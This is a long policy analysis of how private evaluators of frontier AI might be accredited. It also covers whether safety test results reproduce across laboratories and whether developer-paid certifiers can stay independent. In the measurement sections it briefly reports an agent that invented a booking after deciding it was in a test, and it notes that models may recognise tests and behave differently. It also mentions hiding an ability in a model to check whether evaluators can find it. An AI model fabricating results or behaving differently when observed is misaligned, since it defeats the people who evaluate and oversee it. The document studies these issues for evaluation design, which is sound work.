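ARI's plan would produce some of this evidence while government staff and private verifiers examined the same developers. If the verifiers kept missing serious problems that the government found, Scholl's case would be much stronger. If both found the same problems, governments could choose between them mainly on cost and speed. The comparison would need care, because there are few developers to study and a verifier that knows officials are checking the same model will probably try harder than usual.

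Comparing the results of private verifiers and government teams cannot settle how much catastrophic risk the public should accept, or who should decide. A private verifier might be more accurate than any government team and still have no right to make that choice for the public.

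## How recognition by a safety institute differs from accreditation of TÜV or BSI

The American and British AI safety institutes do not approve private certifiers, and probably no other institute does either. The nearest equivalents are the licence that a new Commerce Department official would issue under the FRONTIER Act and the designation that California's Government Operations Agency is preparing. Neither authority is a safety institute, but both would approve certifiers in roughly the way people suggest an institute should.

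Only ISO accreditation is in full operation. Certifiers can apply for EU notification where a national authority is ready, California has not published its criteria, and the federal bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

| | ISO accreditation | EU notification | Proposed US federal licence | California designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | Mostly AI management systems so far, and some biometric products | High-risk AI systems, mainly biometric ones and AI in regulated products | The framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards of the largest frontier developers | The risks of an AI system or model |
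| Against what benchmark | A published standard or certification scheme | The AI Act's requirements, with harmonised standards once they exist | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | None in the law |
| Who chooses the method | Standards committees and scheme owners; a laboratory may use its own method if it can validate it | The Act sets the procedure; the notified body decides whether to add its own tests | The verifier proposes it and the Under Secretary approves it | The applicant proposes it and the agency reviews it |
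| Proof of competence | Documents, an office assessment and witnessed work | An accreditation certificate, or documents for every criterion | A written plan that includes staff qualifications | A written application, under criteria that the law requires by 1 January 2028 and the governor's order by 1 May 2027 |
| Independence from whom | The certifier's own clients | The developer, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | The AI industry | The party under assessment |
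| To whom findings go | The client | The developer; the national authority learns which certificates the body grants or refuses | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | The law does not specify |
| Grounds for losing status | Failure to keep meeting the standard | Failure to meet the criteria or carry out duties | Six grounds, including bad outcomes | Six kinds of failing for the agency to weigh, none of them automatic |
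| Recognition abroad | Mutual recognition between accreditation bodies, with gaps | Throughout the EU | None in the licensing provisions | None |

For a firm like BSI, the biggest change would be who judges the method. When UKAS assesses BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, a committee has already settled what the audit involves, and UKAS only has to decide whether BSI's auditors can carry it out. An applicant for the federal licence or the California designation brings its own method, and an official must decide whether it is sound. UKAS can manage with people who understand auditing and a few specialists, but judging a plan for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires a biologist and someone who has tested models. Safety institutes are more likely than accreditation bodies to employ such people, which is the best argument for involving an institute.

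The government would also learn far more. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier reports to its client, and officials normally see the findings only if the client shows them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's findings would go straight to the Under Secretary. The House text would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive the reports, and let a verifier refer a developer's violations to the federal Attorney General. A verifier would therefore work partly for the government even though the developer hired it. The public would learn less than the government, because the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and people would see only the developer's redacted copy.

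Despite its gaps, ISO accreditation has a clear advantage across borders. The bill's licensing provisions mention neither ISO accreditation nor foreign assessors, so BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 would give it no formal credit in Washington. A verifier with an American licence would have no special standing in Brussels either. Frontier developers sell the same models in many countries and could end up paying for several overlapping assessments. California anticipated this problem, and the enacted text on GovBuddy requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits and reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. BSI might therefore be able to reuse some of its accreditation paperwork there.

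### A 40-person nonprofit applies

Suppose a nonprofit in San Francisco has 40 staff, about 30 of whom test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Donors cover half its costs, and three frontier developers pay for the rest through evaluation and research contracts. It has strong researchers, its own test sets and early access to some unreleased models, but it has no quality manual, little insurance and nobody who reviews a finding independently of the team that produced it. Several of its staff used to work for developers.

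If the nonprofit applied to ANAB for accreditation to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, it would fail quickly, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors with supervised audit experience and the nonprofit's researchers have none. The nonprofit also does not want to audit management systems.

Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is a better fit. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) describes the usual steps for a laboratory: a preliminary assessment, an initial assessment, and then routine surveillance and renewal. The nonprofit could write a quality manual and appoint an independent reviewer within a year, but getting its methods accredited would be harder. Its most routine work, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks that a computer scores the same way every time, might well pass. Yet the work that matters most, such as studying whether a model helps novices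 make a pathogen, probably would not, because the laboratory would have to show how uncertain its result was and there is no settled way to do that.

Its application to become an EU notified body would fail even sooner, because it has no EU company and it tests general-purpose models, which do not need a notified body's certificate. It could set up a Dutch subsidiary and learn to assess biometric systems, but it would still need liability insurance and staff who know EU product law. Its research contracts with developers might also count as forbidden ties. It would do better to work as an external evaluator under the EU's code of practice, where no authority has to approve it first, or as a notified body's subcontractor.

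The nonprofit could probably submit one of the best testing plans of any applicant for the federal licence. It has less experience assessing a developer's governance, which the verifier must also do, but it could hire a subcontractor for that. The most likely reason for the Under Secretary to refuse the licence would be the nonprofit's lack of independence from the AI industry, since developers provide half its income.

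The nonprofit's small size makes this problem harder to solve. At the Federal Reserve's staffing level for the largest banks, 30 testers could cover one or two developers, so a single client might supply half or all of the nonprofit's fees. More clients would make it less dependent on each one, but it would have to hire many more people from a very small pool. An Under Secretary who applied the independence test strictly would exclude some of the people best able to do the work.

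The nonprofit would probably find it easiest to qualify in California. The state's definition of an AI auditor explicitly includes nonprofits and academic institutions, and an applicant must be independent only of the party it assesses. The nonprofit could charge the market rate. It would need a proper conflict-of-interest policy, better records and good cybersecurity. Computing power might be a problem, because the agency must consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An evaluator that needed free computing from the developer to run its tests might fail that criterion, even if the developer never tried to influence a result.

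### A large certification firm applies

A firm like BSI or TÜV SÜD has nearly the opposite strengths to the nonprofit: quality manuals, insurance, experienced auditors and thousands of clients outside AI. It would have little trouble getting or extending an accreditation for management systems. Accreditation to test frontier models would be much harder, because the firm would face the same unsettled methods as the nonprofit and have fewer people who know them.

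Such a firm has the best prospects in the EU, especially if it already works as a notified body for other products, but it would not qualify automatically. Before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, Team-NB warned that notified bodies for medical devices might need an entirely new designation under the AI Act. Under the final text, they must still apply, and the authority could approve a firm for only some types of AI system.

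In Washington, the firm could easily show independence from the AI industry, since fees from a few developers would be a small part of its income. Its plan would be the weak part of its application. If it proposed to assess the risk of biological weapons mainly by reviewing the developer's documents, an expert panel ought to advise against a licence. California's agency could reach the same conclusion under its criterion of "sufficient technical expertise".

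The FRONTIER Act allows the large firm to apply and hire the nonprofit to test the models. But a subcontractor must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier for the work it does, so the nonprofit's contracts with developers would remain a problem. The arrangement would still help somewhat, because the certification firm would pay the nonprofit and no developer could end the relationship simply by cancelling a contract with the nonprofit. The two could not share the work this way for ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from outsourcing audits.

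### How an institute could help without issuing licences

A safety institute could also improve the existing system without deciding who may work, most simply by lending its experts to an accreditation body. Accreditation bodies already use outside technical assessors when their own staff don't know a field, and UKAS hired specialists for its ISO/IEC 42001 pilot. If the San Francisco nonprofit applied for laboratory accreditation, an institute researcher could join the assessment and judge whether its hacking tests were sound, while the accreditation body checked the records and made the decision. This would need no new law and only a few days of the researcher's time. There is no public sign that any AI institute does this yet.

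An institute could also run comparison tests between laboratories, which are routine in other kinds of testing. In chemistry, an organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. An AI institute could train a model to hide a particular ability, give five evaluators the same access for the same two weeks, and see which of them found it. The results would be better evidence of competence than CVs. Evaluators would also learn from the test if the institute explained afterwards what they had missed.

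Members of the international network of institutes have tested models together since 2024, mainly to compare their own methods. Extending these exercises to private evaluators is still largely an idea. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included a shared testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A testbed would provide the equipment for comparison tests, but someone would still have to organise them.

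Singapore has come closest to tying recognition to a government's published methods. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, would accredit firms that test AI. Under the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They also look at the firm's finances, capacity and track record.

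Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, compared with the four or five years common elsewhere, which makes sense when test methods change this fast. The programme covers finished applications rather than frontier models, and a firm must commit to doing business in Singapore, which would put off many foreign evaluators. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system a firm tests. It planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026, and it is unclear whether any firm has completed it yet.

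Singapore is also trying to get its methods into the international system by proposing a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents the standard as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If other countries adopt it, ANAB or UKAS could accredit laboratories against a method that a government developed and tried out first. The American and British institutes also publish guidance, but evaluators don't have to follow it.

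Security is a stronger reason for government involvement. An evaluator testing whether a model can help build a weapon may need secret information to judge the answers, and the results may be dangerous to publish. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The bill he introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release, with one possible 30-day extension.

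Gottheimer is right about the present, but a government could give security clearances to some private evaluators' staff and inspect their offices, as it does for defence contractors. An institute could then tell an accreditation body that a laboratory was secure enough to handle dangerous material, without vouching for its science. No institute appears to offer this kind of approval for AI evaluators.

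An institute could check evaluators by repeating some of their work. If an evaluator issued 20 reports a year and the institute repeated two at random, a single bad report would have a one in ten chance of being chosen, but an evaluator that did poor work on all 20 would be certain to have two bad reports repeated. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this in which a private verifier would do the checking. For an institute to do it, developers would have to keep the tested version of each model and give the institute the same access the evaluator had. Britain's institute might have the staff for a small programme, but the American centre would struggle to run one.

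Cooperation agreements, such as the American centre's voluntary ones with private evaluators, are the only tie that clearly exists today. They can help an evaluator learn the centre's methods, but they are not endorsements. FedScoop noted in June that Congress had never formally authorised the centre, so an administration that lost interest in it could let the agreements lapse.

Lending experts to accreditation bodies and running comparison tests look like the best first steps for safety institutes. Accreditation bodies lack people who can tell a good model evaluation from a bad one, and institutes could fill that gap at modest cost.

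### Britain's data protection hybrid

In data protection, Britain already combines a specialist regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), with ordinary accreditation. Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a company can get a certificate that a particular use of personal data complies with the law. For example, a bank might get its online banking certified.

An organisation called the scheme owner writes the criteria, and the ICO approves them. A certifier that wants to use the scheme gets the owner's agreement and then applies to UKAS. According to the ICO's *How do we become a certification body?*, UKAS assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 17065 and the ICO's additional requirements, a process that takes 6 to 18 months. The certifier must be located in the UK.

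The ICO's *UK additional accreditation requirements for certification bodies (A.43(1)(b))* (2021) fill several gaps that critics have found in AI certification. The certifier can't examine only a company's management system, because the certificate has to cover what the company does with personal data. Technical staff need either a relevant qualification at about the level of a bachelor's degree or significant professional experience, and legal experts need a law degree or its equivalent and data protection experience. The certifier must also publish a summary of each evaluation, including the tests and their results.

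The ICO stays involved after accreditation. The certifier tells the ICO about every application and, just before issuing a certificate, sends it the draft approval with a summary of the reasons. Clients must agree to let the ICO see confidential material from the certification. If the ICO finds that a client does not meet the requirements, it can order the certifier to withhold or withdraw the certificate. UKAS also reports applications, refusals and serious failings to the ICO under a binding agreement. The ICO therefore gets most of the information that the FRONTIER Act would send to the Under Secretary, without running its own licensing system.

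The hybrid has produced five schemes and two certifiers.

| Scheme | ICO approval | Accredited certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | July 2021 | AVID |
| Age-appropriate design of online services | July 2021 | AVID |
| Disposal of IT equipment | July 2021 | ADISA |
| Training and qualifications | December 2022 | None |
| Legal services | February 2024 | ADISA |

This is little progress for five years. The ICO's *Certification FAQs*, updated in February 2026, list the same five schemes that existed two years earlier. The ICO's *Provision of Training and Qualifications Services* lists no accredited certifier for the training scheme, so no company can get an accredited certificate under it. According to the ICO's register, *A-H*, the approvals remain valid, but the ICO is reviewing them because of a 2025 change in the law.

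Little separates the people who write the schemes from the people who certify. The ICO's *ADISA ICT Asset Recovery Certification 8.0* shows that ADISA owns the IT disposal scheme and is its only certifier. The ICO's *Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS)* lists AVID at the same Stockport address as the company that owns both age-related schemes. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to own a scheme, and someone who knows a trade well may be the best person to write its criteria. But a company that wants a certificate in any of these fields has only one certifier to choose from, so there may be no rival to expose that certifier's mistakes.

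Time and cost probably explain part of the shortage. ADISA (2023) said it needed two years to get its standard approved and another year for UKAS accreditation, with seven audits. It has since expanded, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists it as accredited for both IT disposal and legal services. Weak demand is likely the larger cause, because certification is voluntary and companies can show in other ways that they obey the law. A voluntary AI scheme could have the same problem, especially since far fewer companies develop frontier models than handle personal data.

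A safety institute could take the ICO's place in a similar arrangement for AI. It might require evaluators to have tested for dangerous capabilities, to keep models secure, and to send it their draft findings. UKAS would assess evaluators against these requirements and ISO/IEC 17025 or 17065. The San Francisco nonprofit would need a British office and a quality manual, but it could satisfy the experts on its science, which ordinary assessors might struggle to judge.

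Britain's AI Security Institute could agree much of this with UKAS now, but it could not order a certifier to withdraw a certificate unless Parliament gave it that power. The ICO can do so under data protection law, whereas the institute is a research organisation inside a government department.

Somebody would also have to write criteria for the institute to approve. ADISA could do this for the disposal of IT equipment because an auditor can check whether any data can still be read from a wiped hard drive. No comparable check would show that a frontier model's safeguards will hold.

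## Whether AI safety can be measured well enough to certify

Accreditation assumes that two competent laboratories will get about the same result when they test the same thing. A householder who has tap water tested for lead, for example, shouldn't have to care which laboratory does the test. The tests behind an AI model's safety certificate would need to be just as consistent. Otherwise a developer whose model failed at one laboratory could try another, and the public would learn little from either result.

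ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to use valid methods and state the uncertainty of its results. A laboratory should also get similar results when it repeats a test, and its results should agree with those of other laboratories. Evaluators of current AI models can calculate a margin of error and can often repeat their own results, but they have much more trouble matching another laboratory's results or showing that a score reflects danger in the real world.

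### One score and a threshold

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 200 tasks that would be useful to a criminal hacker, and the model completes 20 of them, or 10%. The developer has promised not to release a model that can do more than 12% of such tasks.

The 200 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the laboratory might have set, so a different 200 would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200, or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 6% to 14%. The threshold lies inside the interval, so the laboratory can't tell whether the model is above or below it. If the score stayed at 10%, the laboratory would need about 860 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 12%. Good tasks are expensive to write, and Cybench, a well-known set of professional-level hacking challenges, has only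 40.

Running the same 200 tasks again would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck in the choice of tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. On about half of the tasks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

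Good practice can widen the interval further because it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. Evaluators usually adjust their prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to make these adjustments on different tasks from the ones they report. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final result. If our laboratory kept 50 of its 200 tasks, a score of 10% would have an interval of about 2% to 18%.

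Evaluators can at least report the uncertainty that comes from random variation, and reporting standards have begun to require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a confidence interval or similar measure in its minimum requirements. But such an interval doesn't account for the laboratory's choice of prompts, tools and scoring, which can affect the result more than chance does.

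### When several institutes tested the same model

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise as of November 2026.

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). One benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The institutes agreed on a broad strategy but deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

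| Institute | How it prompted the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no worked examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions tuned to the benchmark, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The gap between the British and American scores is more than 20 times either margin of error, but neither institute made a mistake. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a persistent user would get. The higher American score matters more for a dangerous ability, because a criminal will be persistent too.

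If a second laboratory's better prompts added nine points to the hacking model's score, the score would rise from 10% to 19%, with an interval of about 14% to 24%, and that laboratory would fail the model. A third laboratory with clumsy prompts might score the model at 5% and pass it, and all three laboratories could still report their margins of error correctly.

The pilot also gave some grounds for optimism. The three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, using much the same method. Singapore's institute got a score of 89.9%, while Britain's got 94.8% and the United States' got 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how long the model's reasoning could be. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

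Laboratories can find and remove some disagreements. Commercial certifiers would find this harder, since they compete for clients and have little reason to show each other their code. A certifier working alone might also never notice a problem, because 89.9% looks like a good result unless someone else gets 96%.

Nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents, but the United States did not. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In that half, Singapore ran the main tests while the other institutes translated tasks and graded the results, so it provides little evidence of whether different laboratories would get the same results.

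In the other half, on hacking, the British, Australian and EU teams changed one setting at a time to see what affected the scores. The results are the best evidence that small changes don't always matter. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool, although some average scores fell by five or six points under the new prompts. One reason is that the agents found ways around a missing tool. When they lost direct access to Python, a programming language, they ran it from the command line.

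The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard set-up, one model solved about 68% of the tasks in Intercode but about 11% of those in Cybench, although both benchmarks measure hacking ability. A legal threshold of 12% would therefore be meaningless unless the law also named the benchmark.

Faults in the tests also lowered some scores. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An accreditation body would probably not catch such a mistake by reviewing the laboratory's paperwork, because finding it requires someone to read the records of what the agent did.

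### Two laboratories, one set of instructions

The closest thing to an ordinary comparison between laboratories came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, which gave three models 12 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing confidential notes to outsiders. Each institute wrote six of the tasks and ran all 12 of them ten times per model. They used the same marking criteria and the same AI model as marker, but each built its own test environment.

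| Tasks written by | Model | Fully correct and safe: Singapore's set-up | Fully correct and safe: South Korea's set-up | Fully safe: Singapore's set-up | Fully safe: South Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% | 52% | 57% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% | 55% | 47% |
| South Korea | A | 21% | 20% | 46% | 40% |
| South Korea | B | 36% | 32% | 60% | 53% |
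| South Korea | C | 19% | 18% | 37% | 38% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce when laboratories build their own set-ups. This conclusion is fair for Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the combined scores differ by 23 points. Elsewhere the combined scores are within five points of each other, and the safety scores are always within eight. Even for Model B, the institutes agreed that it almost never mishandled data, but disagreed about how often it finished the job correctly.

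The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two rival certifiers would probably write their own tasks and criteria, whereas these institutes shared both. The scores also leave out cases where an agent never reached the step at which it could have leaked something. For Model A on Singapore's tasks, this removed about 13% of the safety checks in South Korea's set-up but only 2% in Singapore's. An agent that breaks down early can therefore get a similar safety score to one that reached that step and leaked nothing. Each percentage is based on about 60 runs of only six tasks.

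Still, this is consistent with the idea that detailed common instructions help. A certification scheme could go further than the two institutes did by specifying the test environment as well as the tasks, the criteria and the judge.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore has also tried commercial testing. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA began a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and an airport's chatbot. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the tests had to be technical, and an outside firm had to run them on the whole application, not just the model.

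Each client chose the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers chose methods to suit. They seldom used public benchmarks, because those couldn't measure whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents. Tailoring the tests makes sense for the client, but it makes results hard to compare. A firm that tests a hospital's summaries against old patient records is measuring something different from one that attacks an airport chatbot with hostile prompts.

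The pilot cannot show how much testers disagree, because nearly every application had a single tester and the organisers "sought no access to the actual results". They wanted to learn how firms test, and companies may have been more willing to join because their failures would stay private. But if even three applications had each gone to two firms with the same instructions, Singapore would have had some evidence on whether its planned accreditation of testers could deliver consistent results.

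The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that the participants themselves asked for standards under which "same system, two testers = same outcome", and for accreditation of testing firms. The pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), so the organisers could still add a comparison of two testers' results on the same system.

### Who marks the answers

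A test with thousands of long answers is too much for human markers, so evaluators often use another AI model to mark it. This AI judge is part of the measuring instrument, so a laboratory would have to show that it works.

AI judges can be consistent. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge marked the same set of medical answers on two different days, with no significant change in the results. This is good evidence of repeatability but not of accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

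AI judges' agreement with human markers varies widely. In the fraud and leakage tests of July 2025, human markers disagreed with one AI judge on 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human markers. In the later test by Singapore and South Korea, the AI judge matched human markers on more than 95% of the criteria they checked. The tasks were different, but the criteria probably explain much of the improvement, because the markers had to answer narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a particular password, rather than decide whether the agent had behaved safely overall.

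An AI judge may also favour models from the company that made it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that a model's odds of a favourable verdict were about 40% higher when the judge came from the same company. The study covered only four companies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A certification scheme could easily reduce the risk by barring judges made by the developer under assessment.

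Published scores for AI models currently get little checking. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for more than 5,800 models. For 98% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Some of those differences will have innocent explanations, such as different settings, but readers often can't check because about 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

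### Whether the test measures danger

Laboratories could agree perfectly on a useless score, just as a kitchen scale that reads 100 grams heavy gives the same wrong weight in every kitchen. Evaluators therefore also have to show that high scores on a test correlate with the ability to cause harm, and low scores with the lack of that ability.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In the test by Singapore and South Korea, an agent that couldn't open a booking website invented a reservation because it concluded it was in a "demo/test environment". The institutes' guide warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and evaluators don't yet have a good way to measure this. Repeating the test at a second laboratory wouldn't necessarily help, since the model might recognise that test too.

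It is also much easier to prove that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If one tester gets working attack instructions from a model, a second tester can check them, but a failure to get them may only mean that the first tester used the wrong approach. Certificates of safety depend mostly on such failures. An accreditation body could probably accept a laboratory's finding that a model has a dangerous ability well before it could accept a finding that the model lacks one.

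The agreed guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers tests that a computer can mark. It does not yet cover the hardest cases: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These are most of what a certifier of frontier models would need. The institutes plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

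### How long a certificate stays true

A test result describes one version of a model with particular safeguards, tools and settings, so Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse when these change. The model's name is a poor guide to whether they have changed. A company can compress a model to make it cheaper to run without renaming it, and two companies can offer models under the same name with materially different abilities.

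A model can also become more dangerous without being changed, because users may discover better prompts or a new way past the safeguards a month after the laboratory finishes testing it. A certificate would therefore need an expiry date even if the developer changed nothing.

For a frontier model, a certificate valid for some months would be easier to defend than one valid for the four years that the EU's AI Act allows for biometric systems or the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 cycle. But even a Level 1 audit, the lightest that Brundage and colleagues propose, can take a few months, so the developer could replace the model shortly after the certificate was issued.

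A certifier could save time by repeating a short set of tests after each update and doing the full assessment only if the scores changed. However, a short test has a large margin of error. With a fresh set of 200 tasks each time, two scores near 10% have to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using the same tasks for both versions would let the certifier detect somewhat smaller changes, but the developer might have trained the new version on those tasks. Several small updates could also each pass unnoticed and add up to a large change, so the certifier should compare each version with the one it originally certified rather than with the previous version.

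### Auditing the developer's procedures instead

Supporters of management system certificates reply that auditors can avoid these problems by checking the developer's procedures, which usually stay in place when the model changes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) suggests that companies include test attacks on their own models in their ISO/IEC 42001 management systems, so that auditors can check that the testing happens and leads to corrections.

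Certifying a developer's procedures is worthwhile because a developer with no procedure for acting on bad test results is dangerous however good its tests are. Two audit teams would also probably agree more often on whether a committee met than on whether a model can help with a cyberattack, although supporters should test that too.

But the measurement problem remains, because the developer's own measurements can be wrong. Suppose the developer of the hacking model has a rule against releasing anything that scores above 12%. Its staff measure 10%, the committee approves the release, and the auditor confirms that everyone followed the rule. The true figure could still be 14%, or 19% with better prompts. The certificate would accurately report that the developer followed its rule, but the public would learn nothing more about the model from it.

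Certifiers could go further by auditing the quality of the testing. They could check that the developer tuned its prompts on separate tasks, kept full records, reported its uncertainty, and had people check a sample of the AI judge's marks. An auditor would need more technical skill for this than ISO/IEC 42006 requires, but would not need to settle whether the model is safe. The certificate could then state that the developer had tested the model competently for certain abilities by certain methods. Certifiers could probably support that claim now, at least for the automatically marked tests that the institutes' guide covers.

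### What would settle the question

An AI institute could run comparison tests to see whether laboratories agree. It would send frozen versions of several models to, say, eight laboratories, with the same written instructions, and collect their results before any of them saw the others'. Some of the models should have a hidden dangerous ability, so that the test could reveal cases where the laboratories agree on a wrong answer. The institute could follow ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run such comparisons, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists among its references.

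Certification doesn't require laboratories to agree perfectly. Suppose differences in set-up typically made their scores vary by about three points, on top of the sampling error from 200 tasks. With a threshold of 12%, a certifier could then safely pass models that scored below about 5% and fail those that scored above about 20%, but it would have to refuse a verdict on any model in between. The scheme would be usable if most models scored well outside that middle range, but it would be nearly useless if developers released models that scored just under the threshold.

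If the laboratories differed by ten points when given the same instructions, or most of them missed the abilities the organiser had hidden, governments should not accept pass-or-fail certificates for those abilities. If they agreed closely and found the hidden abilities, there would be a strong case for accrediting the laboratories, but only for that kind of test.

Showing that the scores track real danger would take longer. For hacking, researchers could check whether models that do well on the test also do well against realistic copies of company networks. For biological weapons, they can't run the full experiment, so they would have to rely on trials of how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work. A certificate for hacking ability may therefore become credible years before one for biological risk, and a law that required both by the same date could require the biological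 certificate before it was credible.

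## Whether certifiers paid by developers can stay independent

A laboratory could measure a model's dangers accurately and still misreport the results to keep a client. Under most enacted or proposed schemes, the developer chooses and pays its own certifier, and can hire a different one next time.

### When a false pass pays

A false pass is a favourable report on a model or developer that should have failed. A certifier that cared only about money would gain from one when

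F > p × L

where F is the profit it keeps by pleasing the client, p is the chance that somebody exposes the false pass, and L is what the certifier then loses.

Suppose a certifier has six developers as clients. Each brings in $500,000 of profit a year and will stay for another four years if satisfied, so each is worth $2 million. One has a model that ought to fail, and it will move to a rival certifier if it does. If the certifier passes the model anyway, there is a 10% chance that the false pass will be exposed after it has collected its fees. It would then lose its licence and its other five clients, worth $10 million. The false pass therefore gains the certifier $2 million against an expected loss of $1 million. It would stop being profitable if the chance of exposure rose above 20%, or the loss above $20 million.

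| Arrangement | Gain (F) | Chance of exposure (p) | Loss (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $2m | 10% | $10m | $1m | Yes |
| Officials assign the certifier at random | Near zero | 10% | $10m | $1m | No |
| Developers pay into a pool but still choose | $2m | 10% | $10m | $1m | Yes |
| Developer chooses, and a second team repeats one assessment in five | $2m | 24% | $10m | $2.4m | No |
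| Developer chooses, and the certifier owes $15m in damages | $2m | 10% | $25m | $2.5m | No |

Random assignment reduces what a certifier can gain from being lenient. If the verdict has no effect on who gets the next contract, the certifier has no repeat business to protect, though the developer could still offer it consulting work or offer jobs to its staff. Random assignment does not ensure thorough work, however, because a certifier with a guaranteed flat fee can save money by skipping tests.

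Under pooled payment, developers pay into a common fund, which then pays the certifiers. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a pass or bargaining the price down. But if each developer still chooses its certifier, the gain stays at $2 million, because the certifier still needs to please the developer to get the next contract.

Repeat checks raise the chance that a false pass is exposed. If the second team spots 80% of the false passes it looks at, as assumed in the table, the checks add a 16% chance of exposure to the existing 10%. The two overlap slightly, so the total is about 24%.

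Liability raises a certifier's expected loss from issuing a false pass, but the certifier can't lose more than it can pay. If it had $3 million in assets and no insurance, the threat of $15 million in damages would raise its expected loss to only $1.3 million, and issuing the false pass would again be profitable. The FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity for verifiers would remove most of the deterrent from liability.

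A certifier with fewer clients has less to lose if a false pass is exposed. If the certifier had three clients instead of six, it would have only $4 million of other business to lose. A false pass would then be profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeded 50%, and repeating one assessment in five would no longer be enough to deter one. A certifier with a single client would have only its own assets and its reputation to lose.

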